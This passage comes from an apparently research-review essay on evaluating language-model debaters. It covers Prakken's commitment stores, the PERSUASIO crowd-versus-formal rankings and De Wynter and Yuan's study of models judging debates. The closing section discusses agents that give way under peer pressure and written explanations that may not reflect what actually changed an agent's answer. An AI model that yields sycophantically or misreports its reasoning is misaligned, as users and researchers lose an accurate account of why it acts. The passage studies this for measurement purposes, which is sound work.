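| Retract *p* | Withdraw *p* | None needed |

Each participant also has a commitment store, a public record of what they have said or accepted. Claims, concessions and reasons go into the speaker's store, and retractions remove them. Asking "why" leaves the store unchanged. Prakken stresses that commitments need not match beliefs, since a defendant may maintain their innocence while knowing they are guilty. This makes the approach convenient for language models, because nobody has to establish what a model believes.

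The first five moves of Prakken's example work like this:

| Move | Paul's commitments | Olga's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Paul: My car is safe. | safe | none |
| Olga: Why is it safe? | safe | none |
| Paul: Since it has an airbag. | safe, airbag | none |
| Olga: That is true, | safe, airbag | airbag |
| Olga: but this does not make it safe. | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe |

Olga accepts Paul's reason but rejects his conclusion, which is coherent because a car with an airbag can still be unsafe. If she later denied that the car had an airbag without first retracting her concession, the contradiction would be visible in the record. Some systems forbid such a move, while others let Paul demand that she resolve the contradiction.

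The same record would also show when an agent concedes that vans could deliver before 10 a.m. but later raises the delivery problem again. A measure based on stances would miss this, because the agent throughout opposes closing the street.

However, counting unanswered objections would be too crude. Later in the example, Olga cites newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga leaves this objection unanswered and points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul gives up the claim that it is safe. Prakken lets participants postpone a reply in this way because a better argument may make it unnecessary.

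Following the rules also doesn't guarantee a useful discussion. Prakken notes that a participant can often keep asking "why" about each new reason without end. A single model could also write both sides of a coherent dialogue, so coherence doesn't show that two agents influenced each other.

### Winning over a crowd and winning under the rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, applied Prakken's rules to debates in ordinary language. Their platform, PERSUASIO, uses a language model to classify each sentence by type of move and update the commitment stores. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

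The dataset contains 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare in the UK. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine model variants. The variants were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each debating alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also retrieve arguments from a database.

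Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters by their results under the rules, and separately by how persuasive a crowd found them. For the crowd ranking, 3,234 people compared pairs of excerpts, each four turns long. Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every debater $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

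The nine model variants took the top nine places in the crowd ranking. Under the formal rules, a student came first and the top ten consisted of five people and five model variants. (The paper's text mentions six people, but its ranking lists five.) Some debaters changed places dramatically:

| Debater | Crowd ranking | Formal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o team with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 team with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
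| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

The rankings order 38 percent of all pairs of debaters differently, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are better at rhetorical polish than at formal argument, and that the reverse is true of people. This overstates the contrast, because the models still did better than people under the formal rules, placing eighth on average compared with fourteenth for people. People also took all of the bottom eight places.

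Individual places in the rankings are also uncertain. Each student took part in only a few debates, and Mistral Medium working alone, which came second, never faced a person. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the rankings were larger than chance would produce. The crowd read short excerpts, while the formal result depended on the whole debate, so a speaker could do well in four turns and concede later without either ranking being wrong.

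### Why conceding should not always mean losing

Robinson and colleagues call the formal ranking a measure of logical persuasiveness, but the result depends only on which model gives up its main claim. The scoring does not check whether the reasons support the claims, so a model that never concedes can't lose. Each model also judges whether it has conceded, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some may concede more readily than others. For the teams of agents, the prompt used to select each reply ranks conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

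In PERSUASIO, a debater can concede a minor point without penalty but loses by accepting the opponent's opening claim. Deliberation may require accepting such a claim. For example, someone who hears a decisive argument for closing the main street should accept that it ought to close. Prakken suggests that having a winner and a loser may be the main feature that separates persuasion dialogues from deliberation, which aims at a decision about what to do.

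Researchers could keep the commitment stores without declaring a winner, and record how often agents defend or withdraw challenged claims, contradict their commitments, or return to claims they have retracted. An agent that openly retracted its old view would then score as well as one that successfully defended it.

Such a measure would require sorting sentences into moves more accurately. On a test set of 60 sentences, the models Robinson and colleagues considered scored about 0.6 on F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. They often confused a challenge (a "why" that demands a reason) with a neutral question. A program that misses a challenge can't detect that it went unanswered.

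### Debating well and judging a debate

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, also found that a dialogue game needed changes before a model could use it naturally. When GPT-4 Turbo followed the original rules, it sometimes challenged every statement its opponent made, and the rules did not handle concessions well enough. De Wynter and Yuan limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding.

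Of the 51 debates collected, 38 were between a person and a model. People were more satisfied after debating the model with the adjusted rules (3.8 out of 5) than after debating ordinary ChatGPT (3.2). Eleven percent of those who debated the model with the adjusted rules said they had changed their position.

Four other models then analysed the transcripts. They judged whether each argument gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and how strong the argument was, and they also picked a winner. Their agreement with professional annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. De Wynter and Yuan describe this as close to chance, but that understates GPT-4o's agreement, which reached 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant.

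The models' judgments were also less consistent than people's. On average, the models chose the debater they had given the highest total score for argument strength as the winner 55 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the human annotators. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was only 35 percent. The models chose the second player, usually a language model, as the winner in 62 percent of debates, while people did so in 37 percent.

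De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can sustain a convincing debate without understanding its structure. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because the models that analysed the debates weren't the ones that had taken part. They used different models to keep any model from favouring its own text. Labelling an argument is also a different skill from answering it, and many people who argue well would struggle to identify every premise.

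The result is more directly relevant to automatic scoring. Pitre and colleagues use a model to rate how well an agent justifies its stance, and *Beyond Answer Sharing* uses one to detect imitation. De Wynter and Yuan tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better, but researchers still need to compare each model's judgments with people's on the kind of debate they want to score.

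### What each measure would miss

Suppose an agent that opposes closing the main street is told that vans could still deliver before 10 a.m. It might concede under pressure, keep its view and rebut the argument, or change its view because the argument is good. The table shows how each case would score on the measures.

| Measure | Gives way under pressure | Keeps its view with a good rebuttal | Changes because of the argument |
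|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | High if the judge likes its explanation | Zero | High if the judge likes its explanation |
| Responsiveness (Pitre and colleagues) | Counts if it moves towards the average | Does not count | Counts if it moves towards the average |
| Question answering | Passes if it answers | Passes if it answers | Passes if it answers |
| Peer-reference rate | Counts if it names a peer and uses a listed word | Same | Same |
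| Rubric in *Beyond Answer Sharing* | Low if the judge detects imitation | High | High if it explains the change |
| PERSUASIO result | Loses | Does not lose | Loses |
| Commitment record | Coherent if it retracts its old claim | Coherent | Coherent if it retracts its old claim |

Of these measures, the rubric comes closest to distinguishing an agent persuaded by the argument from one that merely gives in. But it relies on the agent's written explanation, and an agent that merely gives in can still write a good one. Batra and colleagues found that agents often had their new answer before they wrote any reasoning, so even a specific and relevant explanation may not describe what caused the change.

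The measures from earlier sections don't answer the question either. Discourse quality could be high in all three cases, and the Deliberative Reason Index would not detect an agent that copied both its considerations and its preference from its peers. Tracking facts would not show whether the delivery arrangement affected anyone, and a no-peer control can't distinguish pressure from persuasion.

A commitment record could make a more direct test easier by showing which claim the agent retracted and which reason came just before. An experimenter could then rerun that turn, replacing the delivery arrangement with an irrelevant reason, such as the age of the town hall, stated just as confidently.
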